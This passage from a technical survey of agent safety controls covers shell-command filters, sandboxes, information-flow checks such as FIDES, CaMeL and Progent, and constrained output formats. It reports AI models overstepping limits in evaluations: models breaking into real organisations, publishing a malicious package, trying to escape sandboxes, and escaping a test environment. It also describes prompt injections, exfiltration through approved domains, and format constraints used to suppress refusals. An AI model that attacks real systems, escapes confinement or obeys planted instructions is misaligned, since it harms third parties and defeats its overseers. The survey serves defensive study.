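| ClawGuardSim (rules) | 24.6% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer (rules) | 57.3% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
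| NeMo Guardrails | 58.2% | 7.6% | 95.2 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.6% | 1.2% | 50.2 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.0% | 1.8% | 459.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.3% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE, fixed rules only | 75.9% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with its language model | 75.9% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE clearly has the best balance in this comparison, but some of the systems it was compared with were weak. ClawGuardSim and OpenClaw4Layer are Liu and colleagues' approximations of published designs. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and GPT-OSS-Safeguard are general content-safety models that were not designed for shell commands.

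Liu and colleagues work through what these rates would mean if 1% of commands were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would catch 76 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

Stricter settings are of limited help because they also block many safe commands. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for concern from 0.15 to 0.10, the fixed rules caught 96.8% of dangerous commands but blocked 23.1% of safe ones, which would be almost 2,300 commands in the same example. Even at the normal settings, CARE blocked 8 to 13% of safe commands in other collections, some of which contained harmless commands that look dangerous. CARE had little effect on ordinary work in a separate test of 300 tasks, where an agent completed 57.0% with it and 57.3% without it.

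Another test used 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder had written in response to requests for attacks. With no filter, 74.8% of them ran successfully in a container. CARE's fixed rules cut this to 37.3%, but the full version let 52.5% through, because its language model approved many commands that the rules had flagged. That language model was also Qwen3-Coder, and Liu and colleagues think it may have approved so many because it had written them itself.

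CARE checks each command separately, so it can also miss harm that an agent spreads over several harmless-looking steps. Its designers say that it only partly reduces risk and that sandboxing is still necessary.

### Limits on files and on the network

To open a file or network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox makes the kernel reject requests outside set limits. These limits apply however a command is written, because the shell's delete command and a line of Python that deletes a file both send the kernel the same request.

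Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, sets out these default limits for shell commands:

- A command can change files only in the project folder and its subfolders.
- It can read the rest of the computer, except for certain denied folders.
- It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains. Claude Code asks the user before it adds a new domain.

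Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. If `npm test` runs a script that runs another script, the last one still can't write outside the project.

A sandbox needs both network limits and file limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's SSH keys, which are files that give access to other machines. Without file limits, the agent could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. For instance, it might add a line to a settings file that the user's terminal runs outside the sandbox the next time it starts.

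The default settings rely heavily on the network limit. Commands can read most of the computer, so a user who wants to keep keys or cloud credentials away from the agent may have to explicitly deny access to the folders that contain them. Otherwise, the secrets stay on the computer only if the proxy blocks attempts to send them out.

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. The agent doesn't have to ask about a command that can't do much damage. The figure measures interruptions and doesn't directly measure harm, but it explains why developers might accept a sandbox when they would turn off a filter that keeps blocking their work.

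The sandbox has gaps, most of which Anthropic documents. It covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in file-editing tools, which follow separate permission rules. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company can switch off these last two behaviors, and must do so to guarantee that commands always run inside the sandbox.

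### What stronger isolation costs

Claude Code's sandbox relies on the same kernel as the rest of the computer. So does an ordinary container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that a single flaw in a shared kernel can be enough for code to escape from a container. Stronger forms of isolation put another kernel in between:

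| Isolation | What the code deals with | Approximate start-up time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | The machine's kernel, with added limits | 30 ms |
| Ordinary container (Docker) | The machine's kernel, with a separate view of files and processes | 300 ms |
| gVisor container | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Its own kernel, on simulated hardware | 100 ms |

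The times come from Wang and Zheng, who designed a competing process sandbox that starts in about 6 ms. They therefore had an interest in showing that the others are slow. A few tenths of a second matter little for one command, but they add up for an agent, which may run dozens in a minute. The times show that a stronger boundary doesn't always take longer to start.

gVisor costs more once a program is running, because the substitute kernel has to handle its requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. Those agents spent 500 to 3,000 ms waiting for each answer from the model, so nobody would have noticed. A coding agent that compiles large projects reads far more files and would probably feel it.

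The main overhead of virtual machines is memory, since each runs its own kernel. One machine can still run hundreds of them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains agents, reports peaks of 1,048 containers and 524 small virtual machines on a production machine. But each virtual machine tends to keep memory it no longer uses, which limits how many can share a machine. A full virtual machine, with a complete operating system, can also take seconds to start and stop, according to earlier work that *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) reviews.

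Anthropic uses three of these methods. In claude.ai conversations, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's computer, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic reasons that developers can often judge a shell command themselves, but most office workers can't, so they need a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

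At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

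Many agents have no such protection. *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found in July 2026 that Codex's developers had put the most work into sandboxing, that Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and that Aider and OpenClaw ran commands directly on the user's machine. For *SideKernel* (2026), Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that fewer than 40% run them in a sandbox. The respondents came mostly from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community and a university, and Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal. Still, people with those connections seem more likely than most to use a sandbox.

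### Project settings that ran too early

A sandbox around the model's commands doesn't protect the user from flaws in the harness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. The project's own settings can include commands that run automatically, and Claude Code read those settings at startup, before it asked. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to look at it could therefore run the stranger's code without agreeing to trust the folder.

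Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Better training couldn't have prevented the flaws, because the harness ran the code before the model had produced any output. Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet, even though its files are already on the user's computer.

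### What an approved domain allows

Claude Cowork's network limits failed in a different way. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of approved domains included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account.

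The proxy worked as designed. It checked that the request was going to an approved domain and let it through. But Anthropic's servers store files for anyone with an account, so approving the domain also allowed uploads to strangers' accounts.

Anthropic now has a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token issued for that session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

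Anthropic concluded that each entry on a list of approved domains is a "capability grant", because it makes available every function that anyone can reach at that domain. Many domains that developers approve without much thought do more than serve downloads. A site that hosts code usually accepts uploads too, and a package registry lets people publish packages as well as install them. An agent that needs only to download therefore also gets access to the upload and publishing functions.

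Narrower rules require the proxy to inspect the request itself. Wang and Zheng's tool can allow or block requests by type and by page address. For encrypted traffic, which is most of the web, this works only if the program in the sandbox accepts a special certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the program's requests. The standard proxy in Claude Code doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the domain name the program gives. Anthropic warns that a program might exploit this to reach a server that isn't on the list.

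Another solution is to allow access to a single function instead of a whole domain. Claude Code's web version does this for git, the tool developers use to store and share code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each operation, for example to confirm that the agent is uploading only to its assigned branch, then adds the real credential and passes the request to GitHub. Even code that takes over the sandbox can't upload the user's work to another repository through this proxy.

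Anthropic also learned from its failures that the standard components (gVisor, the virtual machine software and the kernel's own filters) had all held, and that the weak points were in the software it had written around them. This is probably true of most companies that build agents, because attackers have tested the standard components for years, while a company's own proxy may have had a few months of use.

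### Test environments with an open internet connection

Confinement also fails when someone forgets to turn it on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in its September assessment and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

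In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without escaping from anything. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

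The models' judgement was almost the only protection left, because Anthropic runs such tests without the classifiers that accompany its released models. Each model handled the situation differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable, and attacked it anyway.
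- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it, within an hour.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that part of the test.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried several times to abandon the task, but couldn't, and broke into outside systems.

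In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed the test with stronger evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this more often but went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original route for publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet.

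In tests lasting between 10 and 34 hours, Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An instruction can evidently become less effective within a few turns, while a blocked connection stays blocked however long the agent works.

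Newer models do better, but not well enough to make up for the missing isolation. In simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took these actions only when their output described the environment as simulated, which this time it was. In other tasks that could be finished only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

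In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. Prompts must include the limits on which systems the model may access, worded as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims that might be false ("You do not have internet access"). Software must also monitor each run and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

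Verifying the configuration doesn't help if the sandbox itself has a flaw. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and it has its unreleased models try to break out so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

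## Rules that track where data came from and what an action may do

A sandbox can keep an agent away from unapproved servers, but it can't check whether an email is going to the right person. The mail server is approved, the message is well formed, and the user wants the agent to send email. Whether the email does harm depends on where the address came from. The user may have supplied it, or a stranger may have planted it in a document the agent read.

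Information-flow control, a technique from 1970s computer security, has a program label each piece of data by its origin, carry the labels along as it combines data, and check them before it acts. Two research systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, apply this technique to agents. A third, Progent, from UC Berkeley and two other universities, sets rules for what each tool may do during a given task. All three can stop attacks without having to recognise them.

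### An invoice with a second address

Suppose a user gives an agent a supplier's email address and asks it to tell the supplier, in reply to their latest invoice, that payment will arrive on Friday. An attacker has planted an instruction in the invoice to send the reply to the attacker's address instead.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how FIDES would treat such a message. Each piece of data has two labels. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, written ⊔, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

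T ⊔ U = U

{user, supplier} ⊔ {user, colleague} = {user}

So anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. The user's request counts as trusted, and the mail tool labels the invoice's text as untrusted. The task then goes like this:

1. FIDES stores the invoice's text in a variable. The model that plans the work sees the variable's name but not its contents.
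2. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to read the variable and draft a reply. The draft inherits the label U.
3. The planner calls the email tool with the address from the user's request and the variable that holds the draft.
4. Before the tool runs, the software checks the labels. Its rule says that the decision to send and the recipient must both be trusted, while the body may be untrusted. The reply goes to the supplier.

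Suppose the planner had used the second model to find the reply address in the invoice, and the planted line had caused it to return the attacker's address. That address would be labelled U, so the check in step 4 would fail however plausible the address looked. FIDES would block the call and notify the planner, which could retry using the address in the request.

Another rule lets an email be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. If the draft had used an internal price list, this rule would have blocked the reply even to the real supplier.

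Even in this small example, the label check can't distinguish an honest change of address from an attacker's, because both notices arrive in an invoice and get the same label. Suppliers do sometimes change their addresses, and the software can only block both kinds of notice or ask the user about both. The check also ignores the content of the reply. If the planted line causes the second model to promise twice the amount, the email still goes out, because the rule allows an untrusted body.

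### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

The division between a planner and a second, "quarantined" model comes from a design that Willison proposed in 2023. It had a gap, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. The planner never saw the planted text, but the quarantined model might still return the attacker's address, and nothing checked it. CaMeL closes the gap by turning the plan into a program:

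1. The planner receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, for example to fetch the invoice, have the quarantined model draft a reply and send it.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tags each variable with its sources and permitted readers.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the recipient comes from an untrusted source, it can ask the user.

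*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, which it calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. The invoice can't make the agent forward the user's mailbox, because the plan was complete before the agent opened the invoice.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Li and Zhao used. It plants instructions in the data that tools return, and records separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, but no attack of the kind it covers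 succeeded.

The loss can be larger on other benchmarks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks split among several agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output without having seen any, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

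They also found that the guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL correctly. In one test, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, and so in the request. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words and planned an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

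The fix, which resembles a parameterised query, has agents send each other instructions through one channel and data through another. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels.

### FIDES: planning one step at a time

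The planner in FIDES chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. Untrusted parts of the results are hidden in variables. The planner can read a variable if necessary, but after that its decisions count as untrusted and it loses access to sensitive tools. It can also have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept that answer because one bit is too small to carry an injected instruction.

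FIDES guarantees that secret data doesn't flow directly to places an outsider can see, but it doesn't cover what an outsider might infer from the agent's choice of actions. OpenAI's Safe Url has a similar gap, because a choice among recorded web addresses can reveal part of a secret. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such indirect leaks in CaMeL itself.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions. With label checks it carried out none, and neither did FIDES. The shares of tasks completed without an attack were:

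| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES beats an ordinary agent with the same checks by 8 points on average, or 16 points with the reasoning model o1, which shows that hiding text in variables is useful. But a company deciding whether to add label checks would compare FIDES with the agent in the first column, and FIDES scores about 34 points lower than that agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling variables, which newer models should do less often. Some was intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

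### Progent: rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine that checks tool calls against a list of rules for the current task and doesn't label data. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take. For the invoice, the rules might let the agent read mail and send email only to the supplier's address. A call to send the reply anywhere else matches no rule, so Progent blocks it.

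A model writes the first rules from the user's request, which is often where users state what they authorise. Later the agent may need more. A to-do list in an email, for example, may reveal that the task includes posting to Slack. The model then proposes new rules, and by this time it has read untrusted text. Progent therefore passes the proposal to a solver, a program that settles questions of logic. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

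A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Anything wider needs approval. An injection that fools the rule-writing model still can't gain the agent a new permission unless the approver agrees.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. It had little effect on task completion. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposal to imitate a careless user. The guarantee does not hold under those conditions, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o writes rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed approval.

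A rule that is only in the model's prompt is much weaker. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B followed planted instructions in 86% of attacks with no defence and in 55% with a guardrail in its prompt.

### Attacks written before the defence existed

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, but a real attacker can revise a text that fails. Agents that rely on the model's own resistance can be much more vulnerable to revised attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that fixed injections against GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could adapt the text over up to 64 attempts, injections succeeded on 65.23%.

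Narisetty and colleagues raised this problem for CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems in a June 2026 review. Defences inside the model had also looked strong against fixed attacks, until other researchers adapted their attacks and broke most of a group of twelve defences more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers had validated all the newer systems only on fixed attacks. This is slightly too strong, since Shi and colleagues had tried adaptive attacks on Progent, as the review later acknowledges. But nobody had run a common, independent test across these systems.

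The reviewers then tested Progent themselves, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the model that writes the rules. Their adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. These are averages over three runs:

| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
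| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but with it the agent completed about two-fifths fewer tasks and needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. The attack may have been weak, since Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They also acknowledge that they tested only one small model, one defence and one style of attack, with eight user tasks per setting and no travel tasks. They didn't try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only permitted actions. The second omission matters more, because an attacker who can't change the rules will look for harmful actions that the rules allow.

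*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In its tests, a model repeatedly rewrote injections, with feedback only on whether earlier versions had worked. On an agent built on GPT-4o mini, five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero. The rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. One classifier's failure rate rose from zero to 28.0%.

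### Work that nobody can plan in advance

Suppose an agent is buying something for its user, and the shop's website requires it to log in with a code sent by email. The agent doesn't learn that it needs the user's inbox until it reaches the login page, so CaMeL's program has no step for fetching the code. The instruction to fetch it also comes from an untrusted website.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning, and introduces 60 tasks that all require it. Ordinary agents built on four models completed between 10% and 60% of the new tasks. With Progent, the range was 3% to 25%, because its rules gradually blocked nearly every useful tool. With CaMeL, none of the models completed any tasks, so its 0% attack success rate doesn't show that it can protect a working agent.

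The researchers told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so some failed tasks might have succeeded if a user could have stepped in. The four models are also old, and a stronger planner could anticipate common steps such as logging in. But it still couldn't plan for instructions that appear only on a page it isn't allowed to read.

Meta SecAlign 70B, a trained defence, did better on the same tasks, completing 55.0% of them and letting 9.0% of attacks through. But those attacks were fixed, and Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time. For open-ended work, then, a developer could choose an agent that completes more tasks but will probably fail against a determined attacker, or one that resists such attacks but rarely completes its task.

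Vague requests make the choice harder. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a message says. These requests also give a policy the least information for deciding which actions to allow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who openly and deliberately give up on agents that can solve arbitrary tasks.

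### Who writes the rules, and what the rules miss

CaMeL's designers admit that users have to write its policies and keep them up to date. This makes Willison "deeply nervous" because he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing after two decades in application security. Progent has a model write and update the policies, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee still depends on those policies being correct and complete.

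Someone also has to assign the labels. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This was a sensible way to test the checks, but a deployer doesn't get a list of the fields attackers will use. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label can be serious. Labels can also be wrong from the start. In Anthropic's February exercise, a label check would have marked the pasted prompt as trusted. The rule about readers might still have kept the credentials from leaving if someone had labelled them secret.

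Even correct labels and rules permit some harm. If a user asks an agent to choose and book a hotel, a planted review can lead it to book the attacker's. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests because the booking is within the agent's permissions. All three systems also allow a false summary that misleads the user, because it involves no forbidden tool call.

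Label checks also miss honest mistakes, like the wrongly edited records in Sohail and Haider's trials. If a trusted address book lists two Annas and the agent sends a contract to the wrong one, a check on where the address came from will allow it. The rule about who may read the data would block it only if somebody had already recorded which Anna may see the contract.

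## Output formats that constrain the model, and what happens to its refusals

Policy engines and label checks examine an action after the model has proposed it. Software can also restrict the model's output to a required format while the model is still writing. This keeps malformed commands away from databases and payment systems, but it can also prevent the model from refusing, because a refusal may not fit the format.

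### Masking tokens one at a time

Many programs require JSON, a notation for labelled data. The developer writes a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. A model that is only asked for this format sometimes adds a stray sentence or leaves out a bracket. Constrained decoding prevents these errors. Before the model picks each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

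Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write this as a formula. Let h be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, π(z | h) the model's own probability for the next token z, and A(h) the set of allowed tokens. The constrained probability is

q(z | h) = π(z | h) / α(h) if z is in A(h), and 0 otherwise,

where α(h), the "feasible mass", is the sum of π(z | h) over every token in A(h). The allowed set changes as the model writes. A curly bracket is valid at the start of a JSON reply, for example, but not halfway through a field's name.

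Suppose a shop has a model read customers' emails and fill in a field, "Did the parcel arrive damaged?", that accepts only "yes" or "no". One customer writes only that the parcel came late. If each answer is a single token, the probabilities might look like this:

| Answer | Model's own probability | After the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cannot tell | 90% | 0% |
| yes | 6% | 60% |
| no | 4% | 40% |

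The feasible mass is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, so the constraint multiplies both remaining probabilities by ten. If the software always takes the most likely answer, it enters "yes" on the form, and the shop may pay for damage that nobody reported. The program that reads the form can't distinguish this "yes" from one based on a clear complaint. Adding "cannot tell" to the permitted answers brings the feasible mass back to 1, so the constraint no longer changes the probabilities.

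### Valid output can still be wrong

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) directly compares training with a deterministic control. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained to follow complicated schemas scored 93% on the company's benchmark, and adding constrained decoding, the deterministic control, raised the score to 100%.

Even this guarantee has exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of developer documentation, warns that a reply may break the schema if it reaches the length limit, and that a value chosen from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's feature also can't enforce a minimum or maximum. If a developer caps a refund field at $500, most of the company's software helpers move the cap from the schema to the field's description, so the cap is binding only if the reply is checked afterward.

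The larger limitation is that a value can match the schema and still be wrong. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Constraints raised the share of replies that matched the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. Content also improved, because some errors had only been prices written as text instead of numbers, but other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, which was valid because the schema required just one action. Another model produced both and filled in every field, and it received full marks even though the email's entire text was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

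The constraint can also cause errors. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a model asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply only in JSON answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. They argue that the model would normally have started with a sentence, so forcing it to start with a bracket pushed it into text to which it assigned a low probability, and this made its later output worse. They propose letting the model write a free draft first and then convert it into the required format. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters from 15.24% to 39.0%.

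The effect is probably smaller in large models that reason before they answer, because their reasoning serves as a draft, but it may not disappear. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, diagnose its own mistakes on 100 hard questions. It eventually got 50% of the questions right when it wrote its diagnoses as free text, and 38% when it had to choose from a list of five error types. With the list, it blamed formatting in 96 of its first 100 diagnoses. The drop in accuracy could be chance (p ≈ 0.059), but the skew toward formatting is hard to dismiss. The list had no entry for "unknown", which may have worsened the results.

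A valid format doesn't make an action harmless either. A call that deletes user 7731 can satisfy its schema perfectly, whoever asked for it.

### Interfaces built from approved components

An output format can completely exclude one kind of harm if it has no way to express the harmful part. This is useful when a model designs part of a screen, such as a booking form, and the developer doesn't want to run model-written HTML or scripts.

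A schema in OpenAI's 2024 announcement limits the model to six kinds of interface element, such as buttons and forms, but lets it attach attributes with any name and any value. One attribute suggested in the schema's description is `onClick`, which normally runs code when the user clicks. Output that follows the schema exactly could therefore still contain a script, so the application would have to filter the attributes itself.

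A2UI, an open format started by Google, is stricter. Google's *Introducing A2UI* describes it as a data format, not executable code. It works like this:

1. The application keeps a catalogue of components that its developers have approved, such as a card, a button and a text field.
2. The agent sends JSON that names components from the catalogue and supplies their contents.
3. The application draws them with its own code.

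In an example on the A2UI website, a traveller with a delayed flight asks for the next nonstop with an aisle seat. The agent puts together a flight card, a set of choices and a button.

The agent can't add a script to this screen as long as every component treats its input as plain data. It can still put the wrong departure time on the card. If the catalogue includes an image component that accepts any web address, the agent can also leak data through the address, as in the puffin example. Each component therefore needs the same scrutiny as an approved domain.

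Developers can also add a component that allows executable code again. Google's *A2UI and MCP Apps* describes one that holds a small web application, with its own HTML and JavaScript, inside a frame. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.) For that part of the screen, safety depends on how well the frame isolates the code rather than on the format.

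### When the format has no room for a refusal

If an output format doesn't permit a refusal such as "I won't help with this", every refusal gets a probability of zero, however strongly the model's training favoured it. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) found that ten models, some of them commercial, were more likely to write malicious code when they could reply only in code.

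For JSON replies, OpenAI and Anthropic let a refusal override the schema. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the response then includes a separate `refusal` field, which a program can detect before it looks for data. Anthropic sets the response's stop reason, a short code for why the model stopped writing, to "refusal".

These signals help only if the developer's program checks them. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives with the same HTTP status code as a successful answer, and a refused request in a batch counts as succeeded. A dashboard that tracks only errors would not show these refusals.

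Anthropic's two pages are also slightly inconsistent. *Structured outputs* states that a safety refusal carries the stop reason, while the other page reserves it for refusals by classifiers and lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text. Developers should therefore check the stop reason and then validate the reply against the schema, which should catch a refusal that arrives as a plain sentence.

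A classifier can stop a reply after part of it has reached the application. A program that runs commands as they arrive could already have acted on that part, so it should wait for the stop reason before running any commands.

Anthropic recommends automatically retrying a refused request on another Claude model. This makes sense when a classifier has blocked harmless work, but nobody may see the first refusal. For payments or deletions, a developer may prefer to stop the task and tell someone.

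### Putting "decline" in the schema

Developers who run a model themselves may not have a refusal field. The two open-source tools that Chavan tested, Outlines and XGrammar, block every token that would break the schema, including the first word of an apology, so the schema itself has to include a way to decline.

OpenAI gives similar advice for input that doesn't suit the task. Its models always try to follow the schema, so they may invent values when the input is unrelated. Developers can tell the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence then, and a field can accept "null", meaning no value.

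For a coding agent, the safest design lets the model choose between two complete forms. One contains a command, and the other contains a reason for declining and has no command field. Once the model starts the second form, constrained decoding prevents it from adding a command. A single form with a "decision" field and a "command" field is weaker, because the model can write "decline" in the first field and still fill in the second. The program would then need its own rule to ignore the command.

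This option lets the model refuse, but the model still has to use it at the right times. It might rarely refuse, or refuse whenever a task looks difficult, much as Zhou's model kept blaming formatting. Developers should test for both problems with harmful and ordinary requests.

### Training a model to write harmless code

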